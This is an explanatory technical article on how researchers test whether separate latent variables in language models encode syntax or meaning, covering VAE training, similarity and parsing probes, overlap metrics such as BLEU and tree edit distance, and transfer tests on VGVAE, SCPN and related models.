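# How to test whether a latent variable carries syntax or meaning: transfer tests, probes and disentanglement metrics for language models

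## What it means for a latent variable to carry syntax or meaning

A language model turns each sentence into one or more vectors, which are ordered lists of numbers, and computes its output from them. These vectors are the model's representation of the sentence. Since 2019, researchers have tried to divide this representation into one part that holds the sentence's grammatical form (its syntax) and another that holds its meaning. Some build models with this division designed in, while others look for it in large language models that were not designed to have it. If the division is real, engineers could change a sentence's form without changing its meaning, and linguists would learn whether a system trained on plain text arrives at a distinction that grammarians draw.

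Models designed to separate syntax from meaning use a latent variable for each. A latent variable is an unobserved vector from which, by assumption, a model generates a sentence. The designers intend the syntax variable to carry grammatical form and the meaning variable to carry content, but the names are not evidence that the variables do so.

### The variational autoencoder

Most latent variables for text come from the variational autoencoder, or VAE, whose derivation Felhi (2023), in *Interpretable Sentence Representation with Variational Autoencoders and Attention*, sets out in full. A VAE has two neural networks. The encoder reads a sentence x and outputs a probability distribution q(z|x) over vectors z, usually a Gaussian with its own mean and spread in each coordinate. The decoder takes a vector drawn from that distribution and assigns a probability p(x|z) to every possible sentence,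 normally word by word, with each word depending on the words before it. The designer also fixes a prior p(z), usually a standard normal distribution, which describes z before anyone has seen a sentence. Training then maximises

E[log p(x|z)] − KL(q(z|x) ‖ p(z))

The first term, the reconstruction term, is high when the decoder, given z, assigns a high probability to the input sentence. The second is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which measures how far the encoder's distribution for this sentence is from the prior and equals zero when the two are identical. The expression never exceeds log p(x), the log-probability that the model assigns to the sentence. Nobody can compute log p(x) exactly in a model of useful size, so training raises this lower bound instead.

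The KL term penalizes the encoder for storing information in z. Averaged over the training sentences, it is at least as large as the mutual information between the sentence and z, which is how much knowing z reduces uncertainty about the sentence. Training therefore pushes the encoder to keep a fact in z only if that fact improves reconstruction by more than it increases the KL term.

With text, a model can often minimize its loss by storing nothing in z, because a decoder that sees the preceding words can already predict the next one quite well without it. *Lagging Inference Networks and Posterior Collapse in Variational Autoencoders* (2019) defines this failure, called posterior collapse, as q(z|x) = p(z) for every sentence x, which means the encoder's output is the same whatever the input. The usual remedies weaken the KL penalty or the decoder. *A Tutorial on Deep Latent Variable Models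 of Natural Language* (2018) lists several, including raising the weight on the KL term gradually from 0 to 1 during training, exempting the first few bits from the penalty, and deleting some of the previous words from the decoder's input so that it has to rely on z.

Chen, Tang and colleagues (2019), in *A Multi-Task Approach for Disentangling Syntax and Semantics in Sentence Representations*, extended the VAE to two latent variables, in a model named VGVAE. Write s for the syntax variable and m for the meaning variable. The objective becomes

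E[log p(x|s,m)] − KL(q(s|x) ‖ p(s)) − KL(q(m|x) ‖ p(m))

No term in this formula refers to grammar or meaning. If the two variables have the same kind of prior and the same kind of encoder, swapping s and m throughout leaves the formula unchanged. Requiring the variables to be statistically independent does not make one carry syntax and the other meaning either. Felhi illustrates this with a two-dimensional normal distribution. Its coordinates x₁ and x₂ are independent, but so are x₁ + x₂ and x₁ − x₂, and nothing in the data favours one pair over the other. Getting syntax into s therefore requires either extra training signals, such as paraphrases, or a network design that encourages it.

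Collapse can mislead in another way when a model has two variables. If the syntax variable s collapses and the meaning variable m holds the whole sentence, a test for meaning in s will find none, and the result will look like clean separation.

### Measuring syntax and measuring meaning

A test needs sentences known to share syntax but not meaning, or meaning but not syntax. The simplest criterion for shared syntax is an identical sequence of parts of speech. Acevedo, Laio and Baroni (2026), in *Differential syntactic and semantic encoding in LLMs*, pair "The weary traveler stopped at an inn" with "A clever fox hid behind a bush", which both follow the sequence determiner, adjective, noun, past-tense verb, preposition, determiner, noun. They also point out that two sentences can have the same sequence but differ in structure. In "I ate the mango with a spoon", "with a spoon" modifies "ate",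 whereas in "I liked the twist in the plot", "in the plot" modifies "twist".

Syntax trees record that difference. A constituency tree groups words into phrases, and phrases into larger phrases, up to the whole sentence. Researchers sometimes keep only its top two or three levels as a coarse template. A dependency tree links each word to the word it modifies or completes and labels the link, for example as subject or object. Both kinds of tree usually come from an automatic parser, so parsing errors carry over into the test.

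Meaning has no tree that everyone accepts, so researchers compare pairs of sentences. Some treat two sentences as equal in meaning if one is a paraphrase or translation of the other. Others ask people to rate how close the sentences are in meaning, then check whether a model's similarity scores correlate with the ratings. Both methods are inexact. For example, Acevedo and colleagues give "The rules must be followed with care" as a paraphrase of "We must carefully observe the rules", but it drops the "we".

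The survey *Bridging Compositional and Distributional Semantics* (2025) lists four of the measures this field uses to compare two sentences. Tree edit distance compares their form, and BLEU, METEOR and cosine similarity compare their content. All four are simple enough to check by hand, or nearly so.

Tree edit distance is the smallest number of single-node changes that turn one tree into another, where a change inserts a node, deletes one or replaces its label. The standard algorithm is that of Zhang and Shasha from 1989, which Paaßen (2018), in *Revisiting the tree edit distance and its backtracing*, explains. Chen, Tang and colleagues (2019), in *Controllable Paraphrase Generation with a Syntactic Exemplar*, apply it to constituency trees after removing the words, which is the form that matters here. Take "the dog bit the man" and its passive, "the man was bitten by the dog":

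S(NP(DT, NN), VP(VBD, NP(DT, NN)))

S(NP(DT, NN), VP(VBD, VP(VBN, PP(IN, NP(DT, NN)))))

S, NP, VP and PP stand for sentence, noun phrase, verb phrase and prepositional phrase. DT is a determiner, NN a noun, VBD a past-tense verb, VBN a past participle and IN a preposition. Inserting four nodes (VP, VBN, PP and IN) turns the first tree into the second. The trees have nine and thirteen nodes, and each edit changes the count by at most one, so at least four edits are needed and the distance is 4.

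If every edit counts as 1, changing a singular noun to a plural one (NN to NNS) adds as much to the distance between two trees as turning a noun phrase into a prepositional phrase. Paaßen shows how to weight edits differently, but someone has to choose the weights. Length also matters, because the distance is at least the difference in the trees' number of nodes.

BLEU, a metric from machine translation, measures what proportion of the output's single words, word pairs, triples and quadruples also occur in a reference sentence. It combines the four proportions by a geometric mean and penalises outputs that are too short. A repeated word counts only as many times as it appears in a reference. In Felhi's example, only one "food" in the output "food food food food" counts, because no reference contains the word more than once. BLEU misses similarity in meaning when the words differ. *Rethinking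 Communication Metrics* (2026) compares "The weather is cold today" with "It is freezing today". Two of the second sentence's four words match, but no word pair does, so the score is zero or close to it.

METEOR, another translation score, fixes part of this. It combines precision (the share of the output's words that match) with recall (the share of the reference's words that match), accepts words with the same stem and synonyms from the WordNet dictionary, and lowers the score when the matching words are scattered in short runs. *Meta-evaluation of Conversational Search Evaluation Metrics* (2021) gives the formula. METEOR still depends on word-for-word matches, so neither score gives credit for replacing "London" with "Capital of UK", an example from *Neural Paraphrase Generation with Stacked Residual LSTM Networks* (2016).

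The table scores four sentences against "the dog bit the man". The last two columns are the first two proportions that go into BLEU.

| Sentence | Relation to "the dog bit the man" | Tree edit distance | Matching words | Matching word pairs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| the man was bitten by the dog | same event | 4 | 4 of 7 | 2 of 6 |
| the man bit the dog | roles reversed | 0 | 5 of 5 | 3 of 4 |
| the dog did not bite the man | denial | 3 | 4 of 7 | 2 of 6 |
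| the cat chased the bird | unrelated event | 0 | 2 of 5 | 0 of 4 |

The paraphrase and the denial have identical overlap scores, and the reversal scores higher than both. *Towards Neural Language Evaluators* (2019) reports that, on a standard set of sentence pairs with human similarity ratings, BLEU correlates with the ratings at 0.31, compared with 0.92 for a neural model trained for the similarity task.

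Because of that gap, many studies prefer cosine similarity. A neural encoder turns each sentence into a vector u or v, and the score is u·v / (|u||v|), the cosine of the angle between them, which is 1 if they point the same way and 0 if they are perpendicular. This works for near-synonyms such as "cold" and "freezing", but much less well for small edits that change the meaning. *Training for Compositional Sensitivity Reduces Dense Retrieval Generalization* (2026) lists such edits, including attaching a modifier to a different noun, swapping subject and object, and adding or removing a negation. In *Text Corpora as Concept Fields* (2026), adding two harmless words to a long sentence about research grants gives a cosine of 0.96, while negating one of the sentences gives 0.98.

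Frias (2026), in *Similarity Gates Approve Reversals*, reports a similarity score of 0.96 between an instruction to withhold a study drug and one to administer it, and attributes the high score to shared wording. Reversing an instruction usually changes a word or two, while restating it faithfully replaces most of them. In his texts, natural reversals shared about 72% of their distinct words with the original, and full restatements about 6%. Frias then wrote pairs in which overlap and meaning varied separately. With overlap held fixed, the chance that a pair with the same meaning outscored a pair with opposite meanings ranged from 0.44 to 0.82 across nine encoder set-ups, where 0.5 is guessing. The best two reached 0.79 to 0.90 in separating reversals from paraphrases with equally high overlap. The design had only ten pairs per cell and one annotator, so the exact figures deserve little weight,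 but the mechanism is convincing and applies to every meaning test that uses naturally written paraphrases. A high score on such a test may reflect shared vocabulary, although some encoders do detect reversals when overlap is matched.

### Where syntax and meaning overlap

Even a perfect test would encounter sentences whose syntax and meaning can't be separated. "The man bit the dog" and "the dog bit the man" have the same words and the same syntactic tree, and only word order shows who was bitten, so word order has to count as both syntax and meaning. Changing "the dog bit the man" to the passive "the man was bitten by the dog" gives a new tree but describes the same event, though the emphasis moves from the dog to the man.

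Negation changes the meaning of a sentence but adds very little to its syntax tree. "The drug is not safe" has one more node than "the drug is safe". Pronouns carry both syntax and meaning in one word. In "she saw him" and "he saw her", the choice between "she" and "her" marks the grammatical role, and the choice between "she" and "he" identifies the person. A model asked to put the content of one sentence into the form of another has to decide which sentence determines the pronoun, and either choice will look like an error to some readers.

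Sentence length is perhaps the most troublesome overlap between syntax and meaning. Longer sentences have bigger trees and also convey more information, and paraphrases tend to be of similar length. A variable that recorded only the number of words would score above chance on both a syntax test and a meaning test.

Syntax and meaning are also statistically correlated. Felhi cites counts from a corpus with hand-checked grammar and semantic roles, in which 84% of the phrases naming the doer of an action are grammatical subjects and 58% of those naming the thing acted on are objects. Someone who knows who did what can therefore guess a good part of the grammar.

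Linguists have argued for decades over how separate syntax and meaning are. Generative linguists, following Noam Chomsky, treat syntax as autonomous, with rules that do not depend on meaning. They cite sentences such as "Colorless green ideas sleep furiously", which is grammatical but makes no sense. Functionalist linguists hold that meaning and use shape grammar throughout. Chen and colleagues, whose VGVAE has one latent variable for syntax and one for meaning, do not claim that the two can be fully separated. They look for variables that favour one or the other.

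### Four senses of "carries"

Even once the factors are settled, the claim that a variable carries syntax can mean several things. The review *Use and usability* (Baker, Lange and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes information that is merely present in an internal state, information in a format that a later stage could use, and information that the system does use. For latent variables, we can conveniently sort the senses of "carries" into four, according to what the experimenter does.

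In the decoding sense, a variable carries a factor if one can predict the factor from the variable. To test this, the experimenter trains a probe, a small model that takes the frozen vector as input and predicts, say, whether the sentence is active or passive. *Encoding, Decodability, and Use* (2026) defines decodability relative to a family of probes and an error tolerance, so a variable can contain information about a factor even if the factor is not decodable from it. Suppose half of all sentences are passive and a variable agrees with the true voice in 60% of cases. The variable contains information about voice, but even the best possible probe errs 40% of the time.

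A latent variable carries syntax in the distance sense if sentences with similar syntax have nearby vectors. Syntax is then normally decodable too, since one can label a sentence by looking up its nearest neighbours. But syntax can be decodable even when sentences with similar syntax don't have nearby vectors, as the example below shows.

In the control sense, a variable carries syntax or meaning if changing it changes that factor in the output. To test this, the experimenter gives the decoder the syntax variable from one sentence and the meaning variable from another, then checks whether the generated sentence has the form of the first and the content of the second.

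In the use sense, a latent variable carries syntax or meaning if the model relies on it in ordinary operation, so that removing the information damages the model's behaviour. *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs a Logic of Inference* (2026) collects evidence that what a probe can decode may differ from what the model uses. Trained models encode linguistic properties that their task does not require, and a probe's accuracy need not reflect how much a property matters to the model's behaviour.

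A hypothetical syntax variable has 50 coordinates. The first is +1 for passive sentences and −1 for active ones, and the other 49 record the topic and range from −10 to 10. The decoder multiplies the first coordinate by zero. A probe recovers voice without error, so the variable carries voice in the decoding sense. It does not in the distance sense, because a sentence's nearest neighbours share its topic but can be in either voice. It also fails on control and use, because copying the first coordinate from another sentence or deleting it doesn't change the output. The KL penalty would discourage a VAE from keeping this unused coordinate, but ordinary language models have no such penalty on their internal vectors.

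A latent variable can also control a property of the output without the model ever using it to do so in practice. Suppose a model sets the voice of its output from coordinate A, and a second coordinate, B, overrides A only at values that no real sentence produces. Forcing B to such a value will turn active sentences passive.

### The two-by-two table

Separation is a claim about two variables and two factors, so any test of it has four scores to report, whichever sense of "carries" it adopts. Here are four invented models, scored from 0 to 1 on some test for which an uninformative variable would get 0.10:

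| Model | Syntax variable, syntax test | Syntax variable, meaning test | Meaning variable, syntax test | Meaning variable, meaning test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.90 | 0.90 | 0.90 | 0.90 |
| B | 0.90 | 0.20 | 0.85 | 0.90 |
| C | 0.90 | 0.15 | 0.20 | 0.90 |
| D | 0.10 | 0.10 | 0.90 | 0.90 |

A score of 0.90 on syntax for the syntax variable is consistent with A, B and C, but only C looks like what the designers wanted. In A, both variables are copies of the whole sentence, so syntax and meaning are not separated. In B, the syntax variable holds fairly little information about meaning, but the meaning variable holds nearly all the syntax too. Information about one factor in the variable meant for the other is called leakage, and B leaks in one direction only. D is the collapsed model from earlier, whose syntax variable has no leakage because it has no content.

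*Neural networks are more modular than single neurons suggest* (2026) reduces the table to two numbers, one for syntax and one for meaning. For each test, it subtracts the wrong part's score from the right part's score and divides by the right part's score. For syntax this gives 0 for model A, 0.06 for B, 0.78 for C and −8 for D. The measure has no lower limit, and it discards the absolute level, so scores of 0.02 and 0.01 would give a fairly high 0.50. The four raw scores should always accompany it.

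Each column also needs a floor, the score of unrelated sentences, and a ceiling, the score of a correct human answer. Without them, a score of 0.20 could indicate a little leakage or none. Because the doer of an action is usually the subject and longer sentences usually say more, a variable that held only meaning would still score somewhat above the floor on syntax. The size of that gap depends on the test sentences and has to be measured.

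## One variable for syntax, one for meaning: similarity and transfer tests on the VGVAE model

In 2019 Mingda Chen, Qingming Tang, Sam Wiseman and Kevin Gimpel, at the Toyota Technological Institute at Chicago, published two papers on VGVAE. In the similarity paper they tested whether sentences with similar syntax or similar meaning have similar values of the corresponding variable. In the transfer paper they tested whether each variable controls the syntax or meaning of the generated sentence. The networks are tiny by present standards, but other researchers later reused both the tests and the test sentences.

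### Training VGVAE to separate syntax from meaning

VG stands for the distributions of the two variables, von Mises–Fisher for meaning and Gaussian for syntax. A von Mises–Fisher distribution is roughly a Gaussian on the surface of a sphere, with a mean direction and a number that sets how tightly samples cluster around it. The meaning variable is therefore only a direction, which suits the researchers' use of cosine similarity to compare meaning vectors.

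The meaning encoder averages the vectors of a sentence's words and passes the average through a small neural network. An average doesn't depend on word order, so "the dog bit the man" and "the man bit the dog" get the same meaning variable. Who bit whom can reach the decoder only through the syntax variable. In the simplest version of VGVAE, the syntax encoder averages word vectors too. In the best version, it is a bidirectional LSTM, a network that reads the sentence word by word in both directions and keeps a running memory. Chen and colleagues found it extremely difficult to separate syntax from meaning when the two averaging encoders shared one set of word vectors.

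The two encoders alone separate very little, so the researchers added further training signals. The most important idea uses paraphrases. Let x₁ and x₂ be two sentences with the same meaning, with syntax variables s₁ and s₂ and meaning variables m₁ and m₂. The paraphrase reconstruction loss swaps the meaning variables and asks the decoder to rebuild both sentences anyway, by maximising

E[log p(x₁|s₁,m₂)] + E[log p(x₂|s₂,m₁)]

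To rebuild "the dog bit the man", for instance, the decoder gets the syntax variable s₁ of that sentence and the meaning variable m₂ of "the man was bitten by the dog". Any information about the passive voice in m₂ is misleading, so training discourages the encoder from storing it there. The swap does much less to keep meaning out of the syntax variable. Since s₁ comes from the sentence being rebuilt, the decoder could in principle take everything from s₁ without using m₂, and only the KL penalty and the small size of s₁ work against that.

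A second signal, the discriminative paraphrase loss, acts only on the meaning variable. It requires two paraphrases to have a higher cosine similarity to each other than either has to an unrelated sentence, by a fixed margin. The researchers choose the hardest unrelated sentence, the one the model currently places closest. The word position loss acts on the syntax variable. A small network predicts a word's position in the sentence from that word's vector and the syntax variable. The researchers reasoned that word order contributes little to human ratings of similarity, so it probably belongs with syntax.

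For the transfer paper, Chen and colleagues kept the swap and the word position loss and added two devices to stop the syntax encoder from memorising words. Word noising randomly replaces words in the syntax encoder's input with others that have the same part-of-speech tag, so "funny" may become "muddy", for example. The decoder must still produce the original words, but it can't reliably get them from the syntax variable. This prevents much of the memorising that the swap allows, but it requires a part-of-speech tagger during training, so the model no longer learns from paraphrases alone. Latent codes, the second device, build each word's vector in the syntax encoder from ten two-way codes, which pushes words into shared clusters. One cluster has 12 words, mostly auxiliary verbs such as "could" and "does", and the largest has 41,279, mostly nouns and adjectives.

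Both papers use about half a million training pairs from ParaNMT, a collection of about 50 million English paraphrase pairs produced by machine translation.

### The similarity tests

The researchers tested the meaning variable on the STS benchmark, a set of sentence pairs with human similarity ratings. For each pair, they computed the cosine similarity between the two sentences' meaning variables, then correlated these similarities with the ratings. They repeated this with the syntax variables, which should give a low correlation if the model separates syntax from meaning well.

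No comparable ratings existed for syntax, so the researchers built a parser with no grammar rules. For each test sentence, it finds the sentence with the nearest syntax variable in a large pool of already parsed sentences and copies that sentence's tree. The score is labelled F1, which combines the share of copied phrases that are correct with the share of correct phrases that the copy contains. The researchers drew the pool from five million automatically parsed ParaNMT pairs and removed paraphrases of the test sentences.

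F1 requires both trees to cover the same number of words, so the parser can copy only from sentences of equal length. This also removes sentence length as a confound, because a variable that encoded only length would have no advantage when every candidate has the right length.

The table gives the correlations, multiplied by 100, and the F1 scores.

| Model | Meaning variable, human ratings | Syntax variable, human ratings | Meaning variable, parsing | Syntax variable, parsing |
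|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain VGVAE | 45.5 | 40.8 | 25.2 | 25.0 |
| With word position loss | 51.5 | 28.1 | 24.1 | 28.2 |
| With discriminative paraphrase loss | 68.4 | 37.8 | 25.1 | 26.1 |
| With paraphrase reconstruction loss | 67.9 | 29.6 | 24.7 | 26.9 |
| All three losses | 72.3 | 20.1 | 25.4 | 29.3 |
| All three losses, LSTM networks | 72.9 | 11.3 | 25.3 | 38.8 |

In the plain model, the two variables encode nearly the same information, as one would expect from an objective with no term for grammar or meaning. Each added loss widens the gap between them on the human ratings. The losses that use paraphrases also slightly raise the syntax variable's parsing score, although one of them doesn't involve that variable.

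Copying the tree of a random sentence gives an F1 of 19.2, and choosing the best available neighbour by checking against the correct tree gives 71.1. These are the floor and ceiling for the syntax variable's 38.8 and the meaning variable's 25.3. The syntax variable therefore covers (38.8 − 19.2) / (71.1 − 19.2), or 38%, of the achievable range, and the meaning variable covers (25.3 − 19.2) / (71.1 − 19.2), or 12%. A companion test copies part-of-speech tags instead of trees and gives 46% and 17%. A third uses hand-parsed newspaper sentences of any length and tree edit distance instead of F1, and gives 30% and 10%, though the researchers estimated its ceiling from only 100 sentences. The syntax variable is clearly the better guide to syntax in all three tests, but it covers less than half of the achievable range in each.

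The meaning variable's 12% is harder to interpret. It may be leakage, or it may be syntax that anyone could guess from the meaning. A baseline in the same paper helps a little. It has no latent variables, averages word vectors, and trains only on the discriminative paraphrase loss, yet it reaches a parsing F1 of 25.5, almost the same as the meaning variable's 25.3. The meaning variable's F1 rises only from 25.2 in the plain model to 25.3 in the best one. The extra losses therefore improved the syntax variable but left the meaning variable's syntactic content about the same, perhaps because little of it was removable. The same baseline correlates with the human ratings at 71.9, against 72.9 for the full VGVAE, so the separation contributes very little to a high score on meaning.

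The syntax variable's 11.3 on the human ratings is the figure most likely to mislead, because it doesn't prove that the variable holds almost no meaning. A low score shows only that the variable's overall geometry doesn't follow meaning. A probe can still decode information that barely affects which vectors are close, as with the hypothetical 50-coordinate variable in the previous section. The comparison models include BERT, a large pretrained language model from 2018. Its averaged vectors correlate with the human ratings at only 4.5, well below the syntax variable, while averages of GloVe vectors, which assign each word one fixed vector, reach 39.0. Yet BERT clearly doesn't hold less information about meaning than a list of word vectors.

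The improved models in the transfer paper separate the two variables further on the human ratings, with 74.3 for the meaning variable and 7.4 for the syntax variable. In the 2019 table, the best syntax variable has a parsing F1 of 43.7 and a tagging accuracy of 40.9, and the meaning variable has 20.3 and 24.8. Chen, Wiseman and Gimpel (2020), in *Exemplar-Controllable Paraphrasing and Translation using Bitext*, list the same four numbers but swap the labels, making 40.9 and 24.8 the parsing scores. The later labels are probably correct, since the meaning variable also scored higher on parsing than on tagging in the similarity paper. With the 2019 labels, the meaning variable covers 2% of the achievable parsing range, which would mean almost no syntax leaks into it. With the 2020 labels it covers 11%, about the same as before.

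### How the researchers built the triples

Each item in the transfer test is a triple of sentences. The meaning source supplies the content, the syntax source supplies the form, and the reference is a human-edited sentence that combines the two. Chen and colleagues give this example:

| Role | Sentence |
|---|---|
| Meaning source | his teammates' eyes got an ugly, hostile expression. |
| Syntax source | the smell of flowers was thick and sweet. |
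| Reference | the eyes of his teammates had turned ugly and hostile. |

The researchers started from ParaNMT paraphrase pairs kept out of the training data. Each pair supplied a meaning source and a reference, and a program searched for a third sentence, the syntax source, with similar syntax to the reference but different words. The researchers then edited all three by hand until the meaning source matched the reference in meaning but differed clearly in syntax, and the syntax source matched the reference in syntax. This produced 1,300 triples, 500 for tuning models and 800 for testing them. They filtered and edited the test triples once more.

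The paper's description of the automatic search can't be right as printed. The program was meant to find a syntactically similar sentence, but the paper says it looked for a "high edit distance" between the two sequences of part-of-speech tags, which means dissimilar syntax. The paper also says the search started from the sentence that becomes the meaning source, whose syntax is supposed to differ from the syntax source's.

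The 2020 paper describes the same step for a Chinese test set, where the program picks the sentence with the "most similar syntax", meaning the lowest tag edit distance. An annotator then paraphrased the references, so the syntax match is with the reference, not the meaning source. The test only works with the lowest distance, but Chen's doctoral thesis, *Leveraging Natural Supervision for Language Representation Learning and Generation* (2022), repeats that the distance is "high". In the finished English triples, the syntax sources are closer to the references than the meaning sources are, as intended, with averages of 5.9 and 12.0 tree edits. Hand editing contributed to that, so the averages don't show whether the program picked high or low distances. The error could mislead someone who rebuilds the dataset from the description, but it doesn't affect the scores.

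### Copy baselines, and what a system has to beat

The two copy baselines each return one source unchanged. Copying the meaning source gives a good score for content, and copying the syntax source gives a good score for form, so a program can do well on half of this test without combining anything. The table compares every output with the reference, so higher BLEU and METEOR scores and lower tree edit distance are better.

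| System | BLEU | METEOR | Tree edit distance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Return the meaning source | 18.5 | 28.8 | 12.0 |
| Return the syntax source | 3.3 | 12.1 | 5.9 |
| VGVAE with paraphrase reconstruction loss | 3.5 | 12.6 | 10.6 |
| The same, with word position loss | 4.5 | 13.3 | 10.0 |
| The same, with word position loss and latent codes | 5.9 | 14.5 | 9.0 |
| The same, with word noising only | 13.0 | 23.8 | 6.8 |
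| The same, with all three | 13.6 | 24.8 | 6.7 |
| SCPN, top two levels of the parse | 17.8 | 27.3 | 9.9 |
| SCPN, full parse | 19.2 | 28.4 | 5.9 |

A system can reach a BLEU of 18.5 with no syntactic control by returning the meaning source, and a tree distance of 5.9 with no knowledge of the meaning source by returning the syntax source. Evidence of transfer therefore requires a lower tree distance than the returned meaning source, which shows that the system used the syntax source, and a higher BLEU than the returned syntax source, which shows that it used the meaning source.

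That condition is necessary but weak. The VGVAE in the third row meets it, with a BLEU of 3.5 against 3.3 and a distance of 10.6 against 12.0, yet it is close to useless. A stricter test compares the model with a program that returns the meaning source for some triples and the syntax source for the rest. If the program returned the meaning source two times in three, its average distance would be about 10 and its BLEU roughly 13 or 14. The best VGVAE has the same BLEU at a distance of 6.7, so it does combine the two inputs. Every VGVAE without word noising does worse than some mixture of copying the two sources.

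Word noising improves transfer more than all the other devices combined, raising BLEU from 3.5 to 13.0 and lowering the distance from 10.6 to 6.8. It depends on labels from a part-of-speech tagger. Removing the paraphrase swap lowers BLEU from 3.5 to 2.0.

The similarity tests would not have predicted this result. Chen and colleagues observe that models with better separated variables also generate better, but the trend is loose. On the human ratings, the gap between the two variables is 59.4 points for the model with word position loss and latent codes and 60.9 for the model with word noising alone, yet their BLEU scores in the transfer test are 5.9 and 13.0. The word-noising model's outputs also follow the syntax source much more closely, although its syntax variable does slightly worse on the nearest-neighbour tests.

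The best achievable score is unclear for both measures. The syntax sources are 5.9 edits from the references, so a system that reproduced the syntax source's tree exactly would also score 5.9, and VGVAE, at 6.7, has little room to improve. For BLEU, the closest thing to a human score is the meaning source's 18.5, but that sentence has the right content in the wrong form. Each triple has only one reference, so no one knows how a second careful writer would score.

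### SCPN, the baseline with a parser

*Adversarial Example Generation with Syntactically Controlled Paraphrase Networks* (2018) introduced SCPN, which has no latent variables for syntax or meaning. It has one encoder for the sentence to paraphrase and another for a parse tree written as a string of labels, and its decoder produces a sentence from both. It is trained on machine-made paraphrases that a parser has labelled. In the transfer test, SCPN scores better than VGVAE on every measure when it receives the full parse of the syntax source, but its tree distance rises from 5.9 to 9.9 when it receives only the top two levels.

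Chen and colleagues warn that this is not a like-for-like comparison. SCPN had far more training data and uses a parser at test time, and the tree distance that scores it also depends on a parser. Kumar, Ahuja and colleagues (2020) tested the effect of the data in *Syntax-guided Controlled Generation of Paraphrases* by training SCPN on the same half-million pairs as VGVAE. SCPN's BLEU on the same triples was 6.4, against 13.6 for VGVAE, while its tree distance was still good at 6.2. So with little data, SCPN copied the syntax without preserving the content.

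The same study also checks meaning in two ways that don't rely on shared words. First, the researchers trained a classifier to recognise paraphrases and used it to judge whether each output was a paraphrase of the meaning source. It accepted 99.0% of copies of the meaning source, 14.0% of copies of the syntax source, 15.4% of SCPN's outputs and 70.2% of VGVAE's. Second, three people rated 100 outputs from each system on a scale from 1 (captures none of the meaning) to 4 (captures it perfectly). SCPN averaged 1.24 and VGVAE 1.89.

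The classifier accepts 70% of VGVAE's outputs as paraphrases, but human raters score them 1.89 out of 4, lower than that pass rate would suggest. The human ratings deserve more weight, because the classifier was trained on ordinary paraphrase data, which probably didn't include the broken sentences these models often produce. VGVAE does transfer syntax, but a reader would usually find the meaning badly damaged.

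### Copied lengths, pronouns and phrases

The example outputs show that the damage comes from length, because VGVAE's and SCPN's outputs always had the same length as the syntax source. In one example, the meaning source is "don't you think that's a quite aggressive message?" and the syntax source is "that's worth something, ain't it?" The reference is longer than the syntax source, but VGVAE stops early with "that's impossible message, aren't you?" and SCPN with "that's such news, don't you?" Kumar and colleagues found the same problem on Quora questions. Given "what should be done to get rid of laziness?" as the meaning source and "how can i manage my anger?" as the syntax source, VGVAE produced "how can i get rid of ?"

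The models get pronouns wrong in a similar way. In one triple, the meaning source describes what "i" would do to someone, but VGVAE changes "i" to "she" and SCPN changes it to "you". VGVAE also copies whole phrases from the syntax source. Given "with luck, it may turn out you're right" for meaning and "of course, i could've done better" for syntax, it wrote "of course, i'll be getting lucky". SCPN kept "with luck", since it receives only the syntax source's parse tree, not its words.

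That stray "of course" is direct evidence of leakage. In VGVAE, the syntax variable is the only route from the syntax source to the output, so the phrase must have passed through it. This model's syntax variable has a correlation with human similarity ratings that is close to zero (7.4, the lowest of all the versions), yet it still carried particular words.

Copying function words from the syntax source can also raise the score, because the researchers edited syntax sources and references to match in form, which left them sharing some function words. In one triple, the reference is "she sounds sad. yelling like that." and the syntax source has "like" in the same place. VGVAE kept the word and wrote "she sounds sad. screaming like a scream." SCPN, which had no access to the word, wrote "she's sad. screaming in the air."

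Kumar and colleagues tried to fix the length problem with SGCP, which encodes the syntax source's parse tree only down to a chosen height. The truncated tree specifies which phrases to produce but not how many words go into each one. The version that tries five heights and keeps the output closest in wording to the meaning source reaches a BLEU of 16.4 and a human rating of 2.26. However, its tree distance rises to 8.7 because the truncated tree constrains the output's syntax less.

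### Transfer tests without references

Other groups ran transfer tests in the same period without building triples. Bao, Zhou and colleagues (2019), in *Generating Sentences from Disentangled Syntactic and Semantic Spaces*, introduced DSS-VAE, which also has one latent variable for syntax and one for meaning but learns syntax from a parser's output during training. The syntax variable has to predict the sentence's parse tree, and the meaning variable has to predict its words. Adversary networks try to predict the words from the syntax variable and the tree from the meaning variable, and the encoder trains to make them fail. Two more adversaries each try to rebuild the whole sentence from one of the variables. The researchers added these because a decoder can often guess the right order from a list of words, so a meaning variable with no tree in it might still be enough to reconstruct the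 sentence.

They tested it on 1,000 pairs of unrelated sentences from SNLI, a corpus of short, simple English sentences. Because they had no reference outputs, they compared each output with both of its sources. A good output should share words with the meaning source but not with the syntax source, and its tree should be closer to the syntax source's. Balasubramanian, Kobyzev and colleagues (2020), in *Polarized-VAE*, later ran the same kind of test on their own model and pointed out that the DSS-VAE paper had multiplied its tree distances by ten. The table gives the distances without this multiplication.

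| System | BLEU with meaning source | BLEU with syntax source | Tree distance to meaning source | Tree distance to syntax source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain VAE, from the DSS-VAE paper | 6.81 | 6.68 | 14.9 | 14.9 |
| DSS-VAE | 13.74 | 6.15 | 16.2 | 13.1 |
| Polarized-VAE | 10.78 | 0.92 | 14.1 | 11.7 |

The plain VAE's outputs resemble both sources equally, so it transfers nothing. DSS-VAE separates the two sources, but its trees are still 13.1 edits from the syntax source, where 0 would be an exact match. VGVAE's outputs are only 3.4 edits from their syntax sources on the Chen triples, according to the 2020 follow-up. The models were tested on different sentences, so the comparison is rough, but the gap is wide enough to suggest that DSS-VAE moves the output towards the requested form but seldom matches it.

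DSS-VAE's published examples are short and well matched. With the form of "There is an apple on the table" and the content of "The airplane is in the sky", it produces "There is a airplane in the sky". With the form of "The child is playing in the garden" and the content of "There is a dog behind the door", it produces "A dog is walking behind the door". The second form requires an action, and the content sentence has none, so the model added "walking". Bao and colleagues report better results for compatible sentences than for incompatible ones, such as a 5-word sentence that has to take the form of a 50-word one.

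Polarized-VAE uses a simpler signal: for each variable, training pulls similar sentences together and pushes dissimilar ones apart. Two sentences count as similar in meaning if SNLI's human annotators judged that one follows from the other, and as similar in syntax if the distance between their syntax trees is small enough. A version that used sentence length as a stand-in for syntax produced outputs 1.44 edits closer to the syntax source than to the meaning source, compared with 2.42 for the version that used trees. Length alone thus accounted for more than half of the apparent syntactic transfer, which is a good reason to distrust any tree-distance result that doesn't control for it.

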